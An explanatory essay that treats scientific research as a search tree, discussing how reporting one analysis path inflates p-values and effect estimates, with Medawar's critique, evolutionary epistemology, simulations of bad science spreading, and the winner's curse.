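# Scientific research as tree search: how reporting one path biases published results

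## Research as a branching search, and the paper as one path through it

Scientific research is in large part a search among options. Before publishing a result, researchers choose a question, a design, a set of measurements and a way of analysing the data. They could have chosen differently at each point, and often they tried another option first and abandoned it. These options form a search tree, in which each decision is a fork and a finished study is one path from the root to a leaf. The published paper normally describes the path that led to the result and leaves out most of the others. Scientists, statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about what readers lose by seeing only that path, which depends largely on how the researchers chose it.

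### A memory exercise with twelve analyses

Suppose a team wants to know whether a daily memory exercise raises test scores. It recruits university students and retired adults, and within each group it randomly assigns people either to do the exercise for a month or to carry on as usual. Everyone takes a short attention check before the month begins and three tests at the end: recall of a list of words, recall of a string of digits, and reading comprehension. The team can either keep all participants or exclude those who failed the attention check.

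The tree starts from the question and forks three ways, one for each test. Each of those limbs forks in two, according to the exclusion rule, which makes six. Each of the six forks again, into students and retired adults. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 tips, and every tip is a complete analysis with its own answer to the question of whether the exercise works. (The team could also pool the two groups or average the three tests. Leaving those options out keeps the tree small.)

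A branch is one option at a fork and everything that follows from it. "Word recall" is a branch that holds four of the twelve analyses, and "word recall, everyone kept" is a smaller branch inside it that holds two. Dropping a branch means abandoning it or leaving it out of the paper, along with everything that follows from it. A team that drops the digit test at the first fork discards four analyses, perhaps before running any of them. The reported path is the single sequence of choices that the paper describes, for example word recall, then inattentive participants excluded, then retired adults. Unreported branches are the ones the team tried and left out. If the team ran five analyses and reported one, it has four unreported branches, and the other seven analyses were possible but never run.

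The selection rule is the criterion by which the team continues or reports one branch and drops the others. The team may never have put it into words. It might be "use the test that most other laboratories use", "use the test whose scores survived the computer crash", or "use whichever analysis comes out best". Any of these rules could lead the team to report the same path in exactly the same words.

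Real studies usually branch more than this example. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, lists for its reviewers places where a clinical trial can branch. Investigators may measure pain on several scales and report one, or have both clinicians and patients rate depression and report whichever rating looks better. They may measure an outcome at several times and report only one. Even after choosing a measurement, they can adjust for different sets of patient characteristics or divide a continuous score into categories at different cutoffs.

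### Reading the result at the end of a path

Suppose the team follows the path above and finds that retired adults who did the exercise scored 4 points higher on word recall, out of 100, than those who did not. The 4 points are an effect estimate, which is the best single figure the data give for how much the exercise changes the average score. The estimate will differ from the unknown true effect by some amount because of chance, and this difference is called random error. For example, a few people with good memories happened to land in the exercise group, and a few in the other group slept badly before the test. If the team repeated the study with new people, it might get 1 point or 6, even if the exercise worked exactly as well as before.

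The exercise might do nothing, and the 4-point difference might be due to random error. The null hypothesis is that the exercise makes no difference to the average score, and researchers usually test it by computing a p-value. One way to do this without a formula is to shuffle the labels "exercise" and "no exercise" at random among the retired adults' scores, so that the labels have nothing to do with the scores, then record the difference between the two averages and repeat the process until there are 10,000 shuffles. If 300 of them produce a difference of at least 4 points in either direction, the p-value is 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming that the null hypothesis and everything else in the calculation hold.

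The p-value is not the probability that the exercise is useless, because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis that the exercise is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this mistake first among 25 common ones in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p-value also doesn't imply a large effect, since a big enough study can produce a tiny p-value for a trivial difference.

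By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If the exercise does nothing, an analysis that the team fixed in advance will meet this threshold about one time in twenty. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016, recounts a complaint by the statistician George Cobb that colleges teach the threshold because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. The statement warns that a conclusion does not switch from false to true at the threshold. But a result that meets the threshold is easier to present as a finding, so the threshold often serves as a rule for selecting results.

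The assumptions behind a p-value go beyond the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues stress one that most textbook definitions omit: that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. Each of the ten thousand shuffles recomputed only one analysis. If the team ran all twelve and printed the one with the smallest p-value, a fair simulation of chance would have to do the same on every shuffle. Chance would then produce a p-value as small as the printed one more than 3 times in 100. How much more often depends on how strongly the twelve results are correlated.

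Selection bias is the systematic gap between reported results and the truth that arises when people choose what to report by its result. "Systematic" marks the contrast with random error, which pushes an estimate up about as often as down and so tends to cancel over many studies. A hundred teams that each print their best-looking analysis all err in the same direction, and averaging their papers does not help. (The term has another use in medicine. An older edition of Cochrane's handbook applies "selection bias" to faults in how a trial allocates patients to treatments, and files selective reporting of outcomes under "reporting bias".)

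### Medawar's charge against the scientific paper

*Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), a BBC radio talk by the immunologist Peter Medawar, is the best-known attack on the tidy research paper. (The talk dates from 1963 and was broadcast again in January 1964, according to the BBC's *Programme Index* (1964); citations use both years.) Medawar answered yes, arguing that the paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He did not claim that papers misrepresent facts, or that their interpretations are wrong or deliberately mistaken.

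He criticized the standard layout of a biology paper. The introduction names the field, and a section on previous work concedes that others have come partway to the truth. The methods section follows, and he had no objection to it. In the results section, the author must pretend to have gathered facts without any expectations. The author then waits until the discussion to ask, as if for the first time, whether the facts mean anything.

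Medawar traced this performance to the theory, which he attributed mainly to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, that scientists make discoveries by induction, gathering unprejudiced observations until a general law emerges. He rejected this theory for three reasons. No observation is unprejudiced, since what people notice depends on what they have seen before. Finding an idea and proving it are separate acts, which Mill had treated as one. And no one can derive with certainty a generalisation that contains more information than the facts it is based on. Medawar instead favoured the account he found in William Whewell and Karl Popper, in which scientists guess at a hypothesis, deduce what would follow if it were true, and test those predictions. If a prediction fails, they must discard or change the hypothesis. If it succeeds, they accept the hypothesis only provisionally.

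On this view, a researcher starts with an expectation and uses it to decide which observations are relevant, which methods to use or discard, and which experiments to do. In the search tree, the expectation is the rule for choosing among the early branches, and the traditional paper hides it. Medawar therefore proposed that papers put the discussion first, followed by the facts and experiments, and that scientists admit they reach their hypotheses by guesswork and along "uncharted by-ways of thought". He arranged his talk this way, presenting the hypothesis first and leaving the evidence to later speakers in the series.

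Kozlov and Stuart (2024), in *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories*, credit him with wanting papers to represent the trajectory of research more faithfully. His concrete proposal is narrower. He wanted authors to reorder the sections and be more candid about where their ideas come from, but he did not ask them to list the experiments they abandoned.

Feynman (1965) described the same habit in physics. He opened his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, by remarking that authors "cover all the tracks" and leave out the blind alleys, and that no journal offered a dignified place to describe what one actually did. He used the lecture to give such an account. As an undergraduate he fell in love with the idea that an electron does not act on itself. In graduate school he learned that the idea could not be right as it stood, because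 it failed to explain the resistance an accelerating electron meets. His first attempt to fix it turned out to describe ordinary reflected light. At one stage he and his supervisor, John Wheeler, were considering several rival theories at once.

The educators Susan Howitt and Anna Wilson, quoted in the blog post *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”* (2018), observed in 2014 that papers increasingly open with a hypothesis, much as Medawar wished. They doubted that this had made papers more truthful, because authors may frame the hypothesis afterwards to fit what they found. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, likewise finds that papers suggest a predetermined path and leave out the paths not taken, and adds that the data in the first figure often come from the last experiment.

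### Misdescribed thinking and overstated evidence

Discussions of Medawar's talk often move from one fair complaint to another. The first is that a paper gives a false picture of how its authors reached their idea. The second is that it makes the result look better supported than it is. Ball's *Why science needs to talk about failure* begins with the curated stories that Medawar described and soon turns to drug trials that companies keep quiet about, which can distort the evidence on whether a drug works. The 2018 blog post makes the shift explicitly, moving from Howitt and Wilson's worry about what students learn to papers whose authors describe their design, data collection or analysis falsely or incompletely. Other researchers may waste their time looking for an effect that was never there.

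A paper can give a false account of how its idea arose and still report a sound p-value. Suppose the team testing the memory exercise got its idea by accident. It was studying sleep, one participant mentioned doing memory drills at bedtime, and months of muddled pilot work followed. The team then wrote down a single analysis (word recall, inattentive participants excluded, retired adults), recruited new people, ran only that analysis, and obtained p = 0.03. The paper's introduction presents the idea as following from a review of the literature. That account is false, and Medawar would have objected to it, but the p-value is sound because nothing in the new data influenced the choice of analysis. Feynman's blind alleys were similarly harmless to his readers, because a physicist can check a derivation line by line without knowing how many others failed before it.

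Kozlov and Stuart consider this sort of tidying tolerable as long as the paper's core content stays factual. They argue that some reconstruction is unavoidable because experimenters often learn what their study was about only once the results are in, and that a "semi-fictional" motivation may help the reader follow the findings.

In the reverse case, the team believed from the start that the exercise would help retired adults, and its paper opens with a discussion that truthfully describes the idea as a guess somebody had on a bus. But the team ran all twelve analyses and reported only the one with the smallest p-value, without mentioning the others. The account of where the hypothesis came from is honest, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Picking the best of twelve is arguably part of the team's thinking too, so omitting it also misdescribes how the team reasoned. But suppose the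 team disclosed that it chose the analysis with the smallest p-value, hiding nothing about its reasoning, and still printed 0.03 as though it had run only one analysis. An alert reader could discount the number, but anyone who took it at face value would still be misled.

This case also shows that Kozlov and Stuart's condition is too weak if "factual" means only that each statement is true. If the team leaves out the other eleven analyses, that omission is a fault, but every sentence in the results section can still be accurate: these people took this test, the averages differed by 4 points, and the calculation gave 0.03.

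Not every omission biases the published result. If the team dropped the digit test because a computer crash destroyed the scores before anyone had looked at them, the paper is incomplete, but the p-value for word recall is no less reliable. Cochrane's guidance makes the same distinction, treating selective reporting as a source of bias when the choice of what to report depends on the direction, size or statistical significance of the result. To judge whether the evidence is overstated, a reader needs to know how the team chose which branches to leave out, not only that it left some out.

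Medawar's remedy does not supply it, and may make matters worse. When a paper opens with a hypothesis, readers naturally assume that the authors held it before they saw the data, and count its agreement with the data as a test passed. If the authors in fact arrived at the hypothesis by looking through the twelve results, there was no such test. Zilversmit raised this suspicion in *Letters*, on the correspondence page of *The Scientist*, where he suggested that the hypothesis-first style may overstate the support for an author's claim. Under Wasserstein and Lazar's statement, researchers should instead disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every decision about data collection, every analysis they ran, every p-value they computed, and how they selected what to report. This requires less than some later proposals to publish every branch in full, and it leaves authors free to tell the story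 of the bus as they like.

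## How far research resembles evolution

A team that tries many ideas, drops most of them and builds on the rest is doing something like natural selection. Both processes begin with variation, meaning a set of candidates that differ from one another. Selection then removes most of the candidates, and the survivors become the starting point for the next round, so small changes can add up. The candidates are organisms in biology and hypotheses, designs and analyses in research, where failed tests, sceptical referees or a lack of money take the place of the environment. If word recall gives the memory team its most promising result, its next study might try three lengths of word list, and the team might never return to digits. Some computer programs now run this loop literally, but philosophers described science in these terms decades earlier.

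### Popper's conjectures and Campbell's blind variation

Karl Popper compared research to evolution for most of his life. Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, quotes a 1937 talk in which Popper said that people approach problems by trial and error, as organisms do when they adapt. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper wrote that scientists choose the theory which, "by natural selection, proves itself the fittest to survive". Bold conjectures correspond to variation, and attempts to refute them to selection. He later described the process in four steps: a problem, tentative solutions, the elimination of error by criticism and testing, and the new problems that follow (Critical Rationalism, *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE*).

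Popper first worked the analogy out in detail in "Evolution and the Tree of Knowledge", his 1961 Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford. He described mutations as purely accidental and independent of one another, and he applied the same model to conjectures. He thought that how a theory occurs to somebody is irrelevant to the logic of science, which concerns only what happens to the theory afterwards. However, he found it hard to see how a long run of independent accidents could produce an eye. Medawar, a close friend, discouraged him from publishing the lecture, and it did not appear in print until 1972.

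By then Popper was calling his theory of knowledge "evolutionary epistemology", a name he had borrowed from the American psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell's version was more general. As Stein and Lipton (1989) explain, he began with three cases of fit that seem to need explaining: organisms fit their environments, visual perception fits the scene in front of the viewer, and scientific theories fit the world they describe. He explained all three by what he called blind variation and selective retention.

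The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* divides Campbell's position into three claims. Every gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. Many later processes take shortcuts, as when sight spares an animal from finding obstacles by bumping into them, but these shortcuts arose in the same way. Each shortcut also contains a blind search of its own.

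Variation can be blind even when some options are more likely than others. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* (Heintz, 2018) uses the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's definition, under which variation is blind if the factors that make an idea occur to someone do not include the factors that later make it succeed. A team that considers only tests lasting under an hour has narrowed its search, but its choice among those tests may still be blind.

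### The horse series and the reported path

Textbooks used to illustrate evolution with a row of horses, from the small, many-toed *Hyracotherium* through *Miohippus* and *Merychippus* to the modern *Equus*. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised this picture because the fossil record of the horse family is a bush, and most of its branches died out. In his essay "Life's Little Joke" he added that the row is easy to draw only because the family did so badly that a single genus survives, which leaves just one endpoint to trace back from. Nobody draws such a row for antelopes or rodents, because they have many surviving genera.

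In *Superfluous article of the month* (2019), on Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne points out that anyone can turn a branching bush into a straight line by following one line of ancestry. Evolution from *Hyracotherium* seems to have been heading for the modern horse, *Equus*, because tracing ancestry back from *Equus* leaves out all the other branches. At each fork, nothing marked out the branch that would lead to *Equus*.

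A paper likewise makes a branching project look like a planned sequence. The memory team found its 4-point difference in retired adults, after excluding inattentive participants and settling on word recall. A reader who works backward from that result finds exactly one earlier choice behind each choice, so the sequence looks planned. The account leaves out the other eleven analyses because none of them is an ancestor of the published result.

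Ronald Jenner, a biologist who has published a rebuttal of Gould, objected in a comment on Coyne's post that descent really is linear. In his view, the pictures mislead only when they present cousins as ancestors. That is a fair defence of the drawing, and it also applies to many papers, since they describe a path the researchers did follow. But an accurate line of descent is poor evidence for a general tendency. Someone who saw only the row of horses might conclude that horses tend to evolve large bodies and single toes, and would need to see the branches that evolved differently to check this. Likewise, someone who sees only the 4 points needs the other eleven analyses to judge whether the exercise tends to help. Papers sometimes present cousins as ancestors too. If the data in the first figure come from the last experiment, as Tregoning says they often do, the paper does not show the steps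 in the order they happened.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Scientists seldom guess at random. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a series of theories, each responding to objections to the previous one. Failure therefore influences the next attempt. Mutation lacks this feedback. A hard winter kills thin-coated animals, but it does not make the survivors' genes more likely to mutate towards thicker coats.

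Popper came to agree about science, conceding in a 1965 lecture that trials are not "completely chance-like or random", because an organism learns from its mistakes and stops repeating some of them. He kept the analogy and tried to revise the biology, looking for ways Darwinian selection might imitate the inheritance Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. He submitted a manuscript on this idea, "Lamarckism and DNA", to *Nature*, which rejected it. Nanay reports that biologists responded badly to these efforts.

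Nanay thinks Popper could have made a much simpler repair. Suppose an animal 12 feet tall has offspring of 10, 12 and 14 feet, and only the tallest survives. Its own offspring will vary around 14 feet, so they might be 12, 14 and 16 feet tall. The mutations are still undirected, but selection determines what the next ones modify. Popper was wrong to call mutations independent when he needed only to call them accidental. The repair also helps with his puzzle about the eye, because each accident builds on those that selection has already kept. Research works the same way in this one respect, whether or not its guesses are blind. Nanay leaves open whether the resemblance explains anything about how knowledge grows.

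Heintz argues against Campbell that the search for new scientific ideas is guided, not blind. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness in mechanics helped it to spread. If variation were blind, the same considerations could not have shaped both the invention and its reception. Campbell could answer that Newton's training was a shortcut that rested on earlier trial and error. But then the training would explain most of why Newton had that idea rather than another, leaving little for blind variation to explain. Heintz also finds little support in cognitive psychology for Campbell's claim that each shortcut conceals a further blind search.

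The philosopher Paul Thagard made the most general criticism in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (1980). He identified variation, selection and transmission as the central ingredients of the Darwinian model, called its similarities to science superficial, and argued that the history of science needs a non-Darwinian approach. Science and evolution do differ in selection and transmission as well as in variation. Natural selection has no aim, whereas scientists choose between theories for reasons they can state, dispute and revise. Genes pass from parents to offspring, usually with few copying errors, but ideas can reach a rival laboratory within hours, and Heintz points out that scientists reinterpret them as they take them up. Lakatos argued that scientists abandon theories slowly, and rarely because of one failed test.

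Defenders can answer some of these objections. Slow death is no great problem, since Nanay notes that selection requires only that some candidates leave more descendants than others. Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a chapter of his 1995 book *Without Miracles*, opens by observing that wherever a process resembled learning, biologists first supposed that the environment instructs the organism, and later replaced that theory with one based on selection. This is a reason to take selection seriously as an explanation for how theories spread, but neither this pattern in biology nor the evolution of human brains can show that theories spread this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates the evolution of cognitive organs from the evolution of theories, and treats whether selection models suit theories as an empirical question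 that needs much more work. On the evidence so far, Thagard's doubts about a full Darwinian theory of science look justified, although "superficial" understates the accumulation that Nanay identifies.

Research and evolution also differ in the shape of their trees in two more ways. First, research branches merge easily. The memory team could use an exclusion rule from one abandoned analysis and a scoring method from another in its next study, which would then have two parents, so the result is strictly a network. Lineages can fuse in biology too, as Jenner notes, so this difference is partly a matter of degree. Second, people usually expect science to converge on the truth, while evolution produces diversity. Popper himself observed in the 1961 lecture that pure knowledge grows towards unified theories, in nearly the opposite direction to the evolutionary tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of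 Philosophy says he combined the two pictures "uneasily". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin was more consistent. He let standards of rationality evolve locally too, which seems to leave science without an overall goal, and few have followed him.

### Which differences matter for selective reporting

Most of this dispute is about whether natural selection explains the growth of knowledge. The argument about selective reporting requires only several results that each contain some random error, and a rule that picks one of them because of how it came out. The best-looking of the team's twelve analyses probably owes part of its appearance to luck, whether the team arrived at them blindly or by careful reading. The argument also doesn't depend on how slowly theories are abandoned or whether ideas change as they spread.

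Guidance also matters because a team that chooses its hypotheses well will test more true ones, so its positive results deserve more trust to begin with. But the guidance must not come from the data that will test the idea. Suppose the memory team sees no effect in students, narrows the claim to retired adults, sees a weak effect there, and then excludes inattentive participants. At each step it has learned from a failure, much as Lakatos recommended, but some of what it learned was random error. If the team never tests the revised hypothesis on new data, it has fitted that hypothesis partly to noise.

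Attempts are harder to count when branches of research merge. If one branch takes a method from another, a reader who traces the published path backwards will miss the trials on the other branch. Research may eventually converge on the right answer if later researchers retest a claim and publish their results, but that offers little help to someone who reads the first paper before then.

More importantly, the comparison with evolution makes the reported path look more reliable than it is. Whether a horse survived to breed is a fact, but the 4 points are only an estimate of how well the exercise works, and a rule that favours high estimates will favour lucky errors along with real effects. Each generation of horses also goes through selection again, whereas a published analysis may never be retested.

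### A model of how bad methods spread

Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, whether or not people admire them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that research methods meet Darwin's conditions for natural selection. Methods vary between laboratories, the variation affects careers, and students and imitators copy the methods of successful labs. If careers depend mainly on the number of publications, methods that yield more publications will spread.

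Nobody has to cheat, or even respond to the incentive, for this to happen. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe, whose neck lengthened because longer-necked animals left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched. To check that the argument is coherent, they built a computer simulation of 100 competing labs.

Each lab has three traits that its successors inherit. Effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, measures how rigorously the lab works. Power is the probability that the lab's whole procedure gives a positive result when a hypothesis is true. This is broader than statistical power, which is the probability that a particular statistical test detects a real effect. The replication rate is the share of the lab's studies that repeat published work. Without replication, each round of the simulation goes as follows.

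1. A lab with effort *e* starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Careful labs take longer, so they start fewer studies.
2. It draws a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. A true hypothesis gives a positive result with probability *W*, the lab's power. A false one gives a positive result with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), which is the false-positive rate.
3. The lab publishes the result if it is positive and earns one point. It never publishes a negative result on a new hypothesis.
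4. From ten labs drawn at random, the oldest closes. From another random ten, the lab with the most points founds a new one, which copies its traits with occasional small random changes.

The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which together give a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives the equations' results at that power for three levels of effort.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
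|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A lab that drops from the highest of these levels to the lowest publishes almost nine times as much. A small part of the increase comes from saved time, which lets the lab start 1.6 times as many studies. Most of it comes from each study being over five times as likely to give a positive result, and nearly all of these positive results are false.

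When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 in their simulation and let effort change, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they held effort constant and let power change, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. They concede that no real field would tolerate this.

Low effort, in this sense, can include running many analyses and reporting only the best one. Smaldino and McElreath list choosing the analysis after seeing the data as one of the ways well-meaning researchers produce false findings. Selection can therefore act both within a project, where researchers pick the most flattering result, and across a field, where the habit of choosing results this way spreads.

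They also tested whether replication would help. When a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times the credit it had gained from the finding. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications, though more slowly. To see why, they compared fixed groups of careful and careless labs. With enough replication, the careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and ended up with the most credit. The simulation lets only the lab with the most credit out of ten reproduce, so the luckiest careless labs had a disproportionate influence on the next generation.

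One of the model's results about replication was wrong. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report an independent reconstruction of the model from its written description, which matched the original on four of the five figures of simulation results. The fifth showed what happens when labs can inherit different replication rates, but the original program had used the starting rate throughout instead of each lab's own. In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100% of studies before falling again. A replication always earns half a point, while a new hypothesis earns a full point only if it comes out positive, so at first replication earns more, especially when done carelessly. Once effort has fallen far enough, most new hypotheses come out positive and earn more than replications. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction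 to: ‘The natural selection of bad science’*, accepted the finding and kept their conclusion, which is reasonable because effort still collapses.

The main result also holds when labs reproduce differently. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) made a lab's chance of founding another lab proportional to its score. Kohrt and colleagues note that this did not qualitatively change the results.

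A simulation can show that an explanation is coherent, but not that it is true of actual laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath therefore also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite well-known appeals for larger studies from 1962 onwards. One would expect this if small, cheap studies help careers, but also if participants are expensive and researchers misunderstand power. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

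The model makes some strong assumptions: every hypothesis is either true or false, journals never publish a negative result on a new hypothesis, and labs succeed only through their publication record. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality, and that in some fields this may be enough to maintain standards.

The model's most important assumption is that labs pick hypotheses at random, as in blind variation, so extra effort never leads to a better idea. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort improve the choice of hypothesis as well as the testing, for instance through theoretical work or wider reading. They also changed the formulas for positive results, so that extra rigour can make a lab miss some true findings as well as avoid false ones. In their simulations, effort collapsed whether 1% or 25% of the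 available hypotheses were true. But when labs could raise their chances of picking a true hypothesis from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort increased and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the methods allowed.

Good hypotheses were therefore not enough to keep labs careful unless finding them took effort. A careful lab that cuts its effort slightly starts to test weaker ideas, but it is still rigorous enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less. The guidance behind conjectures that Lakatos described does little to protect a single paper from selective reporting, but it can determine which methods take over a field. It does not guarantee the better outcome. In Stewart and Plotkin's analysis the careless state is also stable, because in a field already in that state, a lab that becomes slightly more careful than its rivals publishes less than they do.

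## How much picking the best branch inflates a result

The memory team ran twelve analyses and published the one with the smallest p-value, a gain of 4 points with p = 0.03. We can use basic probability to work out how wrong a reader would be to take both numbers at face value, and what makes the error larger or smaller in a given search.

### False positives among twelve tests

Suppose that the exercise does nothing, and that the twelve analyses are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. (Analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, and a later step relaxes this assumption.) Each analysis has a 5% chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05 and a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that all twelve miss is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.54, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one false positive. For *K* independent tests the chance is

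1 − (1 − 0.05)^*K*

With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 64%. The same calculation applies to the team's reported p-value of 0.03. The chance that at least one of twelve independent analyses gives p ≤ 0.03 is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%, so a team that searches this way will find a result this good for nearly a third of the exercises it studies that have no effect.

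Drug regulators use a variant of the formula. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, counts only false positives that favour the drug, so each test has a 2.5% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The chance of at least one is then 7% with three independent outcome measures and 22% with ten. Calculated this way, the memory team's risk is 26%. This lower figure is the right one if the team would never have published a finding that the exercise harms memory.

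The Bonferroni method corrects for multiple tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each p-value would have to reach about 0.004, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The team's p-value of 0.03 would not meet that threshold. But readers can apply the correction only if they know that the team ran twelve tests.

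### The winner's curse

Selection also inflates the team's 4-point estimate. The natural unit for this inflation is the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, or more exactly the standard deviation of the estimates the team would get by repeating the study many times. A p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an estimate 2.17 standard errors from zero, so for an estimate of 4 points the standard error is about 1.8 points.

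Suppose now that all twelve analyses have the same true effect, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then simply the one with the luckiest error. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error falls below *x*, the chance that all *K* errors do is Φ(*x*)^*K*. That gives the whole distribution of the largest error, and its average is

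*m*_*K* = ∫ *x* · *K* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For two results the average comes to 1/√π, or 0.56. Larger numbers need a computer or a printed table.

| Independent results | Chance of at least one false positive | Average excess of the best result, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.03 |
| 12 | 46% | 1.63 |
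| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

An excess of 1.63 standard errors is 3 points on the memory team's scale. A team that picked the highest of twelve independent estimates would report, on average, a 3-point gain from an exercise that has no effect. The team would understate the true effect only if all twelve errors were negative, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same item and the one who overestimates it most wins. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that a bidder with a perfect estimate beats nine rivals only when all nine underestimate the value, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same reasoning, if one of the memory team's twelve analyses were perfectly accurate, it would be published about once in 2,000 tries.

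In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same problem for someone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the highest, and named it the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that the estimates are right on average before the choice is made. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or be independent. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero. So the chosen option's average error cannot be negative.

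As Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses, choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision, but the estimate itself is too optimistic. In Gelman's example of a decision tree, chance determines the situation, and the decision maker then picks whichever of two options looks better. If the two are equally good in every situation, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand situations still leaves the estimated value of the whole tree 0.56 too high.

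Real differences between the options reduce the excess, because the best option then wins partly on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options and found an average excess of 0.85 standard errors when the true values were equal. The excess fell to 0.54 when the values were one standard error apart and to 0.21 when they were two apart, even though the decision maker then picked the truly best option 92% of the time. The last two excess figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, and replace the 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper, which were too low because of an error in the simulation.

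### Analyses that share the same data

The memory team's analyses overlap. Word recall is calculated from mostly the same scores whether inattentive participants are kept or excluded, so a lucky draw of participants raises both results. Smith and Winkler illustrated the effect of such overlap with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high only half the time, and picking the higher one adds no bias.

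Between these extremes, suppose that every pair of estimates has the same correlation *r*. Each error then behaves like the sum of two parts:

error of analysis *i* = √*r* × (shared luck) + √(1 − *r*) × (own luck)

The shared part is the same for all the analyses, so it doesn't affect which one comes out highest, and it averages zero. Selection acts only on the second part, which is √(1 − *r*) times as large as the full error, so the excess shrinks by the same factor. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to obtain such averages from the independent case. With *r* = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, and the excess of the best of twelve falls from 1.63 to 0.73. The chance of at least one false positive also falls, from 46% to about 19%.

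Assuming that every pair of analyses is equally correlated oversimplifies the memory study, because the students and the retired adults are different people. If the six analyses within each group have a correlation of 0.8 and the two groups are independent, the excess is about 1.1 standard errors, or 2 points.

Picking the best of several analyses inflates the result less when the analyses are correlated, but correlation doesn't remove the random error they share. If the exercise group happened to include people with good memories, all of the analyses will come out too high. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, even the average of all twelve analyses would have a random error 90% as large as that of a single analysis, so twelve that agree are not much better evidence than one.

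Machine learning offers a large-scale test of this, because researchers have compared image-recognition programs for years on the same test photographs, which should favour programs that happen to suit those photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 programs on ImageNet, a standard collection. On average, any two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity let them guarantee accurate scores for at least four times as many programs as the standard calculation does. It also helps to explain why an earlier team, which included co-author Benjamin Recht, assembled new test photographs and found little sign that the old ones had misled researchers about which programs were better.

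### Searching in several rounds

The formulas so far are for a search that compares all its branches at once. Researchers often search in rounds instead, keeping the best variant and then trying variants of it. If they run five rounds of four variants each, and there are no true differences between any of the variants, every apparent improvement is luck.

If the team scores every variant on new participants, each score has its own error, so the luck of one round's winner does not carry over to the next. The highest of the 20 scores then overstates the truth by 1.87, the same as if the team had tried all 20 variants at once. If the team instead reports the winner of the last round, that score overstates the truth by 1.03, the same as for the best of four.

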